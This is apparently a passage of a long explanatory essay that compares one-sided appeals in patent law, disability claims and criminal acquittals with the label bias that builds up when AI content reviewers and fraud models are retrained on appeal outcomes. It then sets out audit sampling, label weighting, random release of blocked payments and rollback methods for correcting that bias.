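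Masur (2012), in *Inflation Indicators*, replies that reversals should be rare because the patent office arranges its decisions to avoid them. This would explain why there are few reversals, but it doesn't address the citation evidence. Masur's better evidence comes from a leading casebook, in which reversed refusals make up about 13% of the patentability cases, compared with 7.7% of Ouellette's sample. The casebook figure is based on only ten cases out of about 75, so the difference could be chance.

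Ouellette also objects that one-sided appeals predate the problem they are meant to explain. Before 1982, a different court heard appeals from the patent office, also only against refusals, but the complaints about loosening patent law concern the Federal Circuit. Masur answers that all of the older court's judges sat on every case, so no applicant could get a favorable panel by chance. The 12-judge example shows that this makes a large difference.

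Infringement suits may be a more important cause. A court presumes that a granted patent is valid unless the challenger proves otherwise by "clear and convincing evidence". If this requires 75% certainty, a patent that is 70% likely to be invalid survives, even though an examiner should have refused it because examiners need only find that a defect is more likely than not. If the office later treats the ruling as a reason to grant similar applications, the presumption has expanded what can be patented. Among the 324 rulings, Ouellette found only one that set aside an earlier case because that case had used a different standard of proof.

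Masur doubts that judges apply the higher standard, but accepts that both mechanisms could be at work. *Deference Mistakes*, by Masur and Ouellette, later documented the confusion. For example, the Federal Circuit had said in 2001 that it would cancel a granted patent for unclear wording only if the wording was "insolubly ambiguous". The office's appeal board applied this test to new applications, which are not presumed valid. Some of its decisions still did so in 2012, four years after the board had called for a stricter test. An operator makes the same mistake if it turns "we found no clear reason to reverse" into a training label that means "this decision was right".

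### Rai's objections

Ouellette accepts that the office grants too many patents but doubts the effect on the law. Rai (2011), in *Who's Afraid of the Federal Circuit?*, raises nearly the opposite objection. Rai, a former senior official at the office, agrees that reversals of refusals account for a significant part of the law's expansion, but doubts that the office feared them as much as Masur supposes.

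The office kept defending positions that the court had rejected. It lost cases on gene patents in 1993 and 1995, and on software in 1989 and 1994. It also argued for years that examiners could use common sense to judge whether an invention was obvious, despite a series of court opinions against it. Rai suggests that stricter rules had benefits for the office, such as a lighter workload.

Other institutions also pushed towards strictness. The National Institutes of Health worried that patents on gene fragments would obstruct research, and its pressure led the patent office to adopt tougher guidelines in 2001. The office also helped write the government's brief in nine Supreme Court cases in which it disagreed with the Federal Circuit, and its side won all nine.

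Masur replies that an organisation with thousands of examiners can't adjust instantly, and that the office was already granting many gene and software patents before the second reversal in each field. This explains why examiners were inconsistent, but not the 1994 software case, in which, according to Rai, senior officials had packed the office's own appeal panel to make sure it refused the patent. Officials who mainly wanted to avoid reversal would hardly have done that.

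The two critics also disagree with each other about whether reversals mattered, perhaps partly because all four of Rai's gene and software cases fall outside the years Ouellette chose.

| Premise | Main objection | How well it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Only refused applicants appeal | Third parties could already contest a few patents | Nearly true in 2011, less so since |
| The office grants too many patents | Neither critic disputes it | Well |
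| It does so to avoid reversal | It repeatedly defied the court | As one motive among several |
| Reversals widen the law | Most changed little | For genes and software, but not as a general explanation |
| Infringement suits have no net effect | Courts presume that granted patents are valid | Doubtful |

Masur also predicted that the law would have loosened more on questions that arise in appeals against refusals, such as whether an invention is obvious, than on questions that arise only in infringement suits. Checking this would test the theory more directly, but Ouellette's study did not do so.

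### Challenges to granted patents

Before 2011, third parties had some ways to contest a patent at the patent office, but they rarely used them. In the year to September 2010, the office's appeal board received 12,380 ordinary appeals over refused applications and, by Ouellette's figures, at most 96 cases in which a third party might have been contesting a granted patent.

The America Invents Act of 2011 created a stronger procedure, inter partes review, in which anyone except the owner, such as a competitor, can ask the office to cancel a granted patent. A panel of the office's judges hears both sides. Ouellette (2016) explains in *Cuozzo v. Lee and the Potential for Patent Law Deference Mistakes* that the panel does not presume the patent is valid. The office therefore gets a fresh judgment on a decision it would otherwise never have revisited.

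Masur had argued that such a procedure would help only if losing challengers could go to court, because otherwise the office could still avoid reversal by siding with patent owners. Under the new law, losing challengers can appeal, but only if the office agreed to hear the challenge in the first place. A refusal to hear it generally can't be appealed, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Cuozzo v. Lee* in 2016. The office could therefore still avoid court review by declining doubtful challenges.

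The court defers to these panels on facts but decides for itself whether the facts make an invention obvious. Gugliuzza (2022), in *Deference Paradox*, traces this to precedents that treat validity as ultimately a question of law. Oddly, a single examiner's hurried grant gets a strong presumption of validity in an infringement suit, while an expert panel's ruling after hearing both sides gets much less protection on appeal. An operator weighting labels should instead give more weight to a panel's considered ruling than to a single reviewer's quick approval.

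Challengers choose patents that threaten their business, and they need money to bring a challenge. In 2011 the median cost of an older version of the procedure, including a court appeal, was $200,000 for each side. Invalid patents will therefore stand if nobody has a commercial reason to attack them. The share of challenged patents that the office cancels can't show how many of its patents overall are invalid, just as the disputes that campaign groups bring can't show how many violations a platform misses.

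### Social Security disability claims

Masur lists Social Security disability benefits among other areas with one-sided appeals. A state agency makes the first decision on a claim. A refused claimant can ask for a reconsideration, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, then a review by the Social Security Administration's Appeals Council, and can finally go to court. A claimant who wins has nothing to appeal, and normally no one appears at the hearing to argue against the claim.

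Unlike the patent office, the Social Security Administration routinely reviews favourable decisions that nobody has contested. The Social Security Act requires it to check at least half of the state agencies' approvals of disability insurance claims before payments start. As far as feasible, it must choose the approvals most likely to be wrong. This should catch more mistakes than a random sample of the same size, but the error rate among the reviewed approvals will be higher than the rate among all approvals.

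The Appeals Council can open a review of a judge's decision on its own initiative within 60 days. The agency's regulations allow sampling cases at random or targeting particular kinds of case, but forbid selecting cases based on which judge or office decided them.

Before that restriction existed, Congress called for more review of judges' decisions in 1980, and the agency concentrated on judges who approved an unusually large share of claims. The judges' association sued, and in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), a federal court found that judges could reasonably have felt pressure to approve fewer claims. Reviewing only approvals from generous judges can produce the opposite bias to one-sided appeals, because judges can avoid review by refusing more people, whether or not they qualify.

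The agency told Congress that in the 2011 fiscal year it reviewed about 3,700 favourable hearing-level decisions and took action on about 22% of them. Action on a decision doesn't show that the claimant was fit to work, because the Council can send a case back when the judge failed to explain the decision or gather enough evidence, and the claimant may win again. As in Michigan, defective decisions and wrong outcomes need separate labels.

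The agency also gave judges a computer tool that showed why the Council had sent their cases back and how they compared with their colleagues. Most cases reach the Council because a claimant has appealed, so judges mainly learn from this feedback what was wrong with their refusals. The reviews of favourable decisions give them some feedback on their approvals.

Masur points out that a successful disability claimant gains no rights against other private parties, whereas a patent owner can sue people who had no part in the original decision. Wrongly approved benefits still cost the public money, but no individual has as strong a reason to challenge them as a company facing an infringement suit has to challenge a patent.

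### Acquittals

American prosecutors generally can't appeal an acquittal, because the Constitution protects people from a second trial for the same offence. Appeal courts therefore see the rulings that convicted defendants object to, and seldom those that helped a defendant win. According to Masur, Stith argues in *The Risk of Legal Error in Criminal Cases* (1990) that this will mislead judges about what a typical case looks like.

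The resulting drift can go against the people who appeal. Convicted defendants often argue that the trial judge should have excluded certain evidence. The appeal court gives the trial judge considerable latitude, so it often upholds the decision without asking whether it would have made the same one. Masur and Ouellette point out that later judges may take such rulings to mean that they should admit similar evidence. Few appeals concern evidence that a judge wrongly excluded, so few precedents offset this effect, and the law could come to favour the prosecution.

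They found examples of the misreading but do not claim to prove that it changed the law. The mechanism resembles training an AI reviewer on upheld flags when deciders tend to side with the reviewer.

### Courts compared with retrained reviewers

Because only refused applicants appeal, patent appeals leave out the same information as the appeals used to train an AI reviewer. The ratchet in a retrained reviewer is close to Masur's cycle, but it doesn't depend on fear of reversal, the premise that Rai attacked. A model has no reputation to protect, and the labels it receives can be enough to make it drift. Managers would have reason to fear reversal, though, if their company judged them by the overturn rate.

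In Masur's account, a ruling that upholds a refusal leaves the law unchanged, so only reversals change it. The same is true of an AI reviewer if its operator retrains it only on reversals.

Courts also give reasons. When the Federal Circuit reversed a refusal because an examiner had misread an old patent, it explained this in its opinion, so later judges could see that the legal rule had not changed. An "acceptable" label records only the result, so retraining on it may lower the scores of similar items even when the reversal concerned one unusual fact. But one label among thousands barely changes a model, while a single ruling can bind a whole court.

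A court can also notice a trend and resist it. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected the Federal Circuit's rigid test for obviousness. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), it held that merely running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable, which undermined many patents of the kind the office had begun to allow in 2009. Both cases were disputes over granted patents, not appeals by refused applicants. A reviewer trained only on appeals against its flags would never receive the equivalent cases, and there is no higher court above it to look for them.

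## Auditing uncontested decisions and correcting the training data

Appeals don't reveal the violations a reviewer has missed, so the operator has to look for them. The main tool is an audit sample, a set of decisions drawn at random with known probabilities and checked by people, regardless of whether anyone appealed. The operator corrects the training data and the reviewer in five steps: check some passed items, check some flags that nobody appealed, release a few flagged cases if flagging prevents the operator from learning whether the flag was right, weight the labels, and test each new version of the reviewer before it goes live.

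### Checking passed items

In the invented example, the reviewer passes 95,000 items, of which 500 are misses. The operator doesn't know how many are misses, so it draws 2,000 passed items at random and has people label them. Each sampled item represents 47.5 passed items (95,000 / 2,000), so if people find 11 misses in the sample, the estimated total is about 520.

The standard error, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth, is

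95,000 × √(0.00526 × 0.99474 / 2,000) ≈ 154

where 0.00526 is the share of passed items that are misses. About 95% of audits of this size would put the number of misses between 190 and 810, and recall between 85% and 96%. That is a wide range, but appeals gave no estimate at all. Halving the standard error takes four times as many checks.

The reviewer's scores can make the audit more efficient because many misses score just below the threshold. Suppose 400 of the 500 misses are among the 4,750 highest-scoring passed items, and the operator splits its 2,000 checks equally between those items and the remaining passed items.

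| Passed items | Number | Misses | Checks | Misses found on average | Each find counts as | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest-scoring | 4,750 | 400 | 1,000 | 84 | 4.75 | 42 |
| All others | 90,250 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 90.25 | 95 |

The combined standard error is √(42² + 95²), or about 104. A simple random sample would need roughly 4,400 checks to do as well.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring items, so an operator who only wanted to count misses should check about 1,400 of those and 600 of the high-scoring ones. That would reduce the standard error to 97. But the equal split finds about 85 violating items to train on, compared with 10 or 11 in the simple random sample, which is probably worth the small loss of precision. The operator shouldn't skip the low-scoring items, since a new kind of violation may score close to zero.

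*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible version of this design, which Pinterest uses. Every day, the system draws posts with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score, and a language model labels them. Each post counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so the scores affect which posts the model examines but don't bias the prevalence estimate. A small constant added to every score gives even the safest-looking posts a chance of selection. In three policy areas, using the risk scores raised the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4.

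Favouring high scores helps only up to a point. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, multiplying by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Multiplying by the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the score itself, because the rare low-scoring finds then carried very large weights.

Pinterest weights items by views to measure how often users see violations. An operator who wants to measure how often the reviewer errs should weight every item equally instead.

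Audits of passed items can also reverse the ratchet. In the earlier example of weight-loss posts, a reviewer trained on its original labels and all appeal outcomes stopped flagging the group at the third retraining, when 593 of the group's 1,250 labels (47%) were "violating". If the next 1,000 posts of this kind are all among the 4,750 highest-scoring passed items, the split audit will check about 210 of them and find 147 violations. This raises the "violating" share of the group's labels to just under 51%, and the reviewer starts flagging the group again. A simple random sample would include only about 21 of these posts per round, so the same correction would take eight rounds. Either audit works only if the operator hasn't also labelled the unchecked posts "acceptable".

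### When the auditors are wrong

Misses are so rare among passed items that auditors who are good enough for appeals can make an audit useless. Suppose they err 10% of the time, like the people who decide appeals in the example. Among 2,000 passed items, they would recognise nine or ten real misses and wrongly report 199 correctly passed items as misses. The operator would then estimate 9,900 misses across all passed items instead of 500.

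Real auditors should do much better than this, since most passed items are plainly harmless. But wrongly condemning even 0.5% of acceptable items would almost double the estimate.

Dobi and colleagues use a standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen. If auditors recognise a share *r* of violations and wrongly report a share *f* of acceptable items, then

true share = (measured share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

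With the 10% error rates, this gives (10.42% − 10%) / (90% − 10%), or 0.53%, which is correct. But the operator must know *f* almost exactly. If *f* were 9.5% and the operator assumed 10%, the formula would give a negative number of misses.

A better remedy is to have a second person check every item that the first auditor reports, and a third check whatever the second confirms. If their mistakes were independent, the 199 false reports would fall to 20 and then to two, while seven or eight of the real misses would remain. This takes fewer than 240 extra checks. The mistakes won't be fully independent, though. Pinterest's experts usually find that a false report concerns borderline material, and several people may misjudge the same borderline post in the same way.

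### Checking flags that nobody appealed

The next sample comes from the 4,250 flags that were not appealed. In the example, 200 of them are wrong. If people check 500 at random, they will find about 24 wrong ones, which gives an estimate of 200 wrong flags among the 4,250, with a standard error of about 40.

The operator can now calculate the appeal probabilities. After correcting for the deciders' errors, the operator finds that 300 of the appealed flags were wrong and 450 were right.

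- Wrongly flagged parties: 300 / (300 + 200) = 60% appeal
- Rightly flagged parties: 450 / (450 + 4,050) = 10% appeal

The second figure is precise. The first is less precise because, based on the audit, the number of unappealed wrong flags could plausibly be anywhere from 120 to 280, which would put the probability between 52% and 71%.

These are averages, so a large platform should calculate the probabilities separately for each language and each rule, and recalculate them whenever the appeal form changes.

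Each wrong flag the audit finds has also left someone's post down or claim unpaid. The operator should correct those decisions too, as Michigan eventually did for tens of thousands of people who had never appealed.

### Releasing a few blocked payments

A moderator can judge a removed post without restoring it, but a bank can't learn how blocked payments would have turned out unless it lets some of them through.

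Manapat's 2015 talk about the payments company Stripe, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, explained how to do this with a small amount of randomness. If the system allows a random 5% of the payments it would normally block, each one it allows stands for 20 such payments, so it counts 20 times both in measuring the model and in training the next one. Ordinary payments, which the system was certain to allow, count once. Manapat said that without this correction, a new model becomes biased towards the fraud that the old model failed to stop.

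Releasing blocked payments lets real fraud through. In Dhama's hypothetical month, a payment network blocks 4,000 fraudulent payments. If it also blocks 1,000 good ones, releasing 5% of the blocked payments lets through about 200 frauds and 50 good payments. Counting each released payment 20 times shows that 80% of blocks were right and that the model stopped 4,000 frauds. If the average fraud is worth $100, this information costs $20,000 a month, and the released frauds also cause trouble for 200 cardholders.

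A bank can lower that cost by releasing borderline payments more often than clearly suspicious ones. A payment released with a probability of 20% then gets a weight of 5 in the training data, and one released with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 100. The weights must match the real probabilities, so the system has to record each probability when it makes the decision. If the bank never releases payments above $1,000, it saves money but learns nothing about its mistakes on those payments.

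Random release is unsuitable when a single mistake could do serious harm. It is also unnecessary when a person can judge the flagged item directly, which includes most posts and code changes.

### Random investigations in insurance and tax

Insurers find out about fraud only by investigating claims, and they usually investigate the ones with the highest fraud scores. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulates what a model learns from claims chosen this way.

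Each simulated claim had two characteristics, measured from 0 to 1, and the model had to learn a weight for how much each contributed to the chance of fraud. The true weights were 1 and 1, and the model's initial guess was 2 and 1. When the insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted chance of fraud, it only chose claims with both characteristics equal to 1. The model could learn the sum of the two weights from such claims, but not each weight separately. After 1,000 investigations, its estimates had settled on the wrong values.

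Revelas and colleagues then chose claims at random in proportion to their predicted chance of fraud, so a claim rated 60% was three times as likely to be investigated as one rated 20%. This method recovered both weights. They conjecture that it will always do so under certain conditions, but have not proved this.

The simulation is extreme, because a claim with the maximum of both characteristics was always available. Random selection also tended to pick claims that were less likely to be fraudulent. A claim at the maximum of both characteristics was fraudulent 88% of the time, compared with 73% for one in the middle of both ranges, where random selection made most of its choices.

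Evidence from real tax returns gives less support to random audits for catching more offenders, but it does support them for measurement. For many years, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year, as well as its ordinary audits of suspicious ones. It uses the random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to report, and it trains the model that scores returns on these audits rather than the ordinary ones.

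*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate other ways of choosing 600 tax returns a year to audit. In the table, bias is the average error in the estimate of underreporting, and spread is how much the estimate varied between runs.

| Method of selection | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits that changed the tax by less than $200 |
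|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest predicted underreporting | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted, plus some random returns | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random, favouring risky returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Always choosing the highest predictions recovered the most money, although the differences between the first three methods were within the margin of error. The tax returns varied so much from year to year that the model kept learning without deliberate exploration. But its estimate of total underreporting was badly biased.

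Henderson and colleagues prefer the third method because its estimate is unbiased in theory, and US government agencies often require unbiased estimates. But its estimates have a large spread. The typical error, which combines bias and spread, is about 31% for the third method, 19% for the first and 10% for the second. An operator with no legal duty to produce unbiased estimates may well do better by adding some random cases to the most suspicious ones.

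They also found that training on non-random audits as well as random ones improved the predictions. An operator can therefore still train on its appeals, provided it weights them properly.

### Weighting the labels

Of the 1,000 weight-loss posts that the reviewer flagged, 700 broke the rules, but only 250 led to appeals. If deciders had judged every appeal correctly, 70 labels would be "violating" and 180 "acceptable", and the group would look 28% violating. Weighting each label by one divided by its appeal probability reverses the selection:

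- Violating: 70 × 1/0.1 = 700
- Acceptable: 180 × 1/0.6 = 300

The group's violation rate is back to the correct 70%. This result is fairly robust to errors in the operator's estimate for wrongly flagged parties. If that estimate were 52% or 71% instead of 60%, the group's violation rate would come out at 67% or 74%, respectively.

When deciders err 10% of the time, the same weights give 74%, because the 81 upheld flags count ten times each and 18 of them are wrong. The operator should therefore correct for the deciders' errors before applying the weights.

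These weights can't be estimated from appeals alone. The same 250 appeals would fit a violation rate of 28% if everyone in the group were equally likely to appeal, or 82% if every wrongly flagged person appealed. Liu and colleagues make the same point about selective labels in general: without some restriction on how cases were selected, the data usually yield only a range of possible answers.

Passed items have no such weight, because it would be one divided by the chance that the author appeals, which is zero. Reporter appeals don't solve this, since the chance that a reporter appeals is unknown for most items and zero for many. A passed item can get a weight only from a check that could have selected it.

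The audits make a simpler set of weights possible. Each checked item counts for the number of items it represents:

| Items | Number | Checked | Weight of each label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Appealed flags | 750 | 750 | 1 |
| Unappealed flags | 4,250 | 500 | 8.5 |
| Highest-scoring passed items | 4,750 | 1,000 | 4.75 |
| Other passed items | 90,250 | 1,000 | 90.25 |

The weighted labels represent all 100,000 items. For the weight-loss posts, the 250 appeals count once each. The audit also checks about 88 of the 750 unappealed flags, and each gets a weight of 8.5, so together they represent the 630 violating and 120 acceptable posts that nobody appealed. The group is again 70% violating in the weighted data, apart from sampling error, and the operator didn't have to assume that everyone with a wrong flag was equally likely to appeal. The weights of 1/0.6 and 1/0.1 are still useful between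 audits, or for groups too small to have their own sample.

Because of the large weight in the last row, a single harmless post that an auditor mislabels would count as 90 violations in training. Capping the weights, for example at 20, makes training more stable but adds some bias. The operator should cap them only for training, because capped weights would make the count of misses too low.

### Correcting fraud labels for several losses at once

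Random release fixes only one gap in a bank's records. In Dhama's example, the bank approves 60% of frauds, someone reports 67% of those, and 62.5% of the reports arrive in time for training. Together, these rates mean that 10,000 frauds produce 2,500 usable labels, or 25%, so each label should count four times.

Dhama's estimator does this for each payment separately and combines the weights with a model's prediction. In its simplest form,

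corrected value = prediction + weight × (label − prediction)

if a label arrived, and just the prediction if none did.

Suppose a model gives a certain type of payment a 30% chance of being fraudulent, but half of these payments are fraudulent. The bank gets a label for a quarter of them, so the weight is 4. A payment labelled "fraud" gets a corrected value of 0.3 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.1, and one labelled "good" gets 0.3 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.9. The labelled payments average 1.1 and the unlabelled ones keep the model's 0.3, so the average over all payments is 0.25 × 1.1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.5, the true rate. A value such as 3.1 can't be a single payment's probability of fraud, so the bank fits a second model to the corrected values and trains its fraud detector on that model's output.

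The full version applies a separate correction for approval, reporting and delay. At each stage, either the probability or the prediction must be right, but not necessarily both. Dhama also adjusts the labels for known error rates, much as Pinterest adjusts its audit.

The method relies on assumptions that a bank can check only in part:

- Every payment must have some chance of getting through each stage. If a bank blocks an entire category of merchants, the estimator can only extrapolate from other payments.
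- Among payments that look the same in the data, fraud must not affect which ones the bank approves. This fails if the bank acts on private alerts that the payment network can't see, and the estimator then understates fraud among blocked payments. Reporting and delay need similar assumptions.
- The bank must know how often labels are wrong. Dhama suggests independent investigations of a sample of payments as one source.

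Dhama supports the method with proofs and hypothetical numbers rather than a trial on real payments, and notes that nobody can validate it directly when the true labels are missing. A bank that releases some blocked payments at random could test part of the method by comparing the corrected values with what happened.

A bank should try simple weighting before a method like Dhama's. *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) compared several ways of predicting the results of live tests from past data at Adyen, a payments company. Simple weighting worked well, but a method from the same family as Dhama's, which combined weights with a model's predictions, showed almost no correlation with the live results. This failure is puzzling because, in theory, a poor model should do little harm if the weights are right, and Egg calls for further investigation.

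### Approving a new version

A retrained reviewer should go live only if it stays within separate limits on misses and wrong flags. Per 100,000 items, the version that released the weight-loss posts made 300 fewer wrong flags but 700 more misses, so it would have passed a test of wrong flags alone.

Each limit needs two sets of data. The first is a fixed test set that the operator never uses for training. It should include confirmed misses from earlier audits, wrong flags that nobody appealed, and many ordinary items. Because the items stay the same, any change in the result comes from the reviewer. The operator can also use the set to check whether the reviewer still catches older attacks that have become rare.

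A fixed set gradually stops resembling current traffic, so the operator also needs fresh audits. The operator can audit efficiently by running the new version silently beside the current one and checking the items on which they disagree. Where they agree, they make the same errors, which cancel out of the comparison.

Suppose the new version would pass 1,000 posts that the current version flags, but otherwise agrees with it. If people check 300 of those posts at random and find 210 violations, the new version would add an estimated 700 misses, with a standard error of 26. Comparing two separate audits of 2,000 passed items would give a standard error of about 280. The operator still needs to check some items on which the versions agree, because both may miss the same violations.

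When flagging a case prevents anyone from seeing its outcome, the randomly released cases can be used to test the reviewer. Adyen already tries randomly chosen payment settings on a small part of its traffic to find ones that make banks more likely to approve payments. Egg reweighted those records to predict how new versions would perform, and the predictions had a correlation above 0.8 with live test results in every week studied. The estimates became stable only at around a million transactions, which is more than most small operators have. Adyen uses the method to decide which versions to test live, but doesn't approve them on this evidence alone.

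The limits should be measured from a fixed starting point as well as from the previous version. If each retraining loses 2% of the violations that the last version caught, each step looks acceptable, but after ten retrainings recall has fallen from 90% to 74%.

Luo and Gao recommend measuring the auditors' accuracy again after any change to the product, the traffic, the guidelines or the model that does the labelling. They also show that labelling errors make real changes look smaller. If auditors recognise 90% of misses and wrongly report 10% of other items as misses, a rise of 100 misses will appear as a rise of 80.

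### Warning signs and rollback

Between audits, several cheap signals can show that something may have gone wrong. None of them proves it.

| Sign | Possible harmless cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Flags and appeals both fall after a retraining | Fewer violations arrived | Items the old version would have flagged |
| Flags fall sharply in one language | A spam campaign ended | Passed items in that language |
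| User reports rise for one kind of item | A news event or an organised campaign | A random sample of that kind, reported or not |
| Nearly all new labels for one kind of item are "acceptable" | The reviewer really was too strict | Unappealed flags on that kind |
| One or two items account for much of the estimated misses | Chance | Those items again, then a larger sample |

User reports alone are a poor alarm. At Pinterest, the prevalence of violations had only a weak correlation with confirmed reports.

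The operator should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, because a team that has just launched a new version has reasons to explain away bad results. In the example, the approved version misses 500 items and the split audit has a standard error of about 100, so a reasonable trigger is an estimate above 700. Releasing the weight-loss posts would raise the true figure to 1,200, and the estimate would almost certainly exceed 700. If the true figure were still 500, about one audit in 25 would exceed 700 by chance, usually because the low-scoring sample happened to contain three or four misses, each counting as 90.

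Before acting on an alarm, the operator should recheck the items behind it. Pinterest relabels the same sample and sends experts the posts that most influence the estimate. If the recheck confirms the rise, the operator restores the previous model and its threshold, then runs that model on everything the faulty version passed.

After restoring the model, the operator has to set aside the batch of labels that caused the problem until someone has examined them. If those labels stay in the training set, the next retraining will repeat the mistake. For AI reviewers that look up past decisions, the operator also has to set aside the stored cases until someone has examined them.

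Sometimes the old version fails against a new attack that the new version handles well. The operator can then keep the new version and use the old version's decisions only for the affected kind of item.

### The case against audits

The audits in this example take 2,500 checks, not counting second opinions. At two minutes each, that is 83 hours of work for 100,000 decisions. The work grows much more slowly than the number of decisions, because a sample's precision depends mainly on the number of checks. A platform with 100 million decisions could estimate its miss rate about as well with the same 2,500 checks, though it would need more to study each language separately.

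If a small team checks 300 passed items and finds no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. A team using an AI code reviewer will usually learn more by testing it on known bugs than by doing a random audit.

Pinterest reports that labelling with language models cut its cost per 1,000 labels by about 95%. Pinterest requires each model to pass a test on expert-labelled posts before launch, and people then recheck a random sample of its daily labels. It also keeps the labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules.

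Audits are easy to cut from a budget because they catch few offenders. *Tax Gap* (2024), by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the IRS's annual random audit sample fell from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 14,200 for 2015. The IRS expects it to stay at 4,000 because of declining resources. Australia's tax office reduced its random samples for three years during natural disasters and COVID-19. An operator can expect similar pressure to cut audits after a few that find little.

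Privacy is the strongest objection to random audits, because they examine people whom nobody suspects. Auditing a public post is a minor intrusion, but a random tax audit can involve checking almost every line of a return. In Henderson and colleagues' data, more than half of the randomly chosen taxpayers owed practically nothing extra. Private messages and medical claims deserve at least as much protection as tax returns, and for some of them the operator may have to accept not knowing how much it misses.

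Pinterest limits the intrusion by giving the labelling model the post without the user's identity, restricting access to the results and deleting them after a set time. It also takes no action against posts or users based on the audit. This prevents people from being punished because their posts happened to be sampled, but it leaves known violations online. Removing a clearly harmful post without penalising its author seems a better compromise.

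Even careful auditors miss a lot. In random IRS audits for 2014 to 2016, examiners found underreporting by individuals worth $145 billion a year. According to GAO, the IRS raised this to $278 billion after estimating what its best examiners would have found. The UK's tax authority, HMRC, also multiplies its audit results to allow for what auditors miss. It bases the multipliers on expert judgment, which it considers the most suitable method.

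Such adjustments rely on differences between examiners, so they can't reveal something that every examiner overlooks. In an IRS pilot, specialists in wealthy taxpayers and the examiners who normally carry out the random audits independently reviewed the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million. The two groups generally identified different potential problems. An operator can run the same test by having a second team with different training, such as native speakers of the language or specialists in the type of fraud, also review part of each audit sample.
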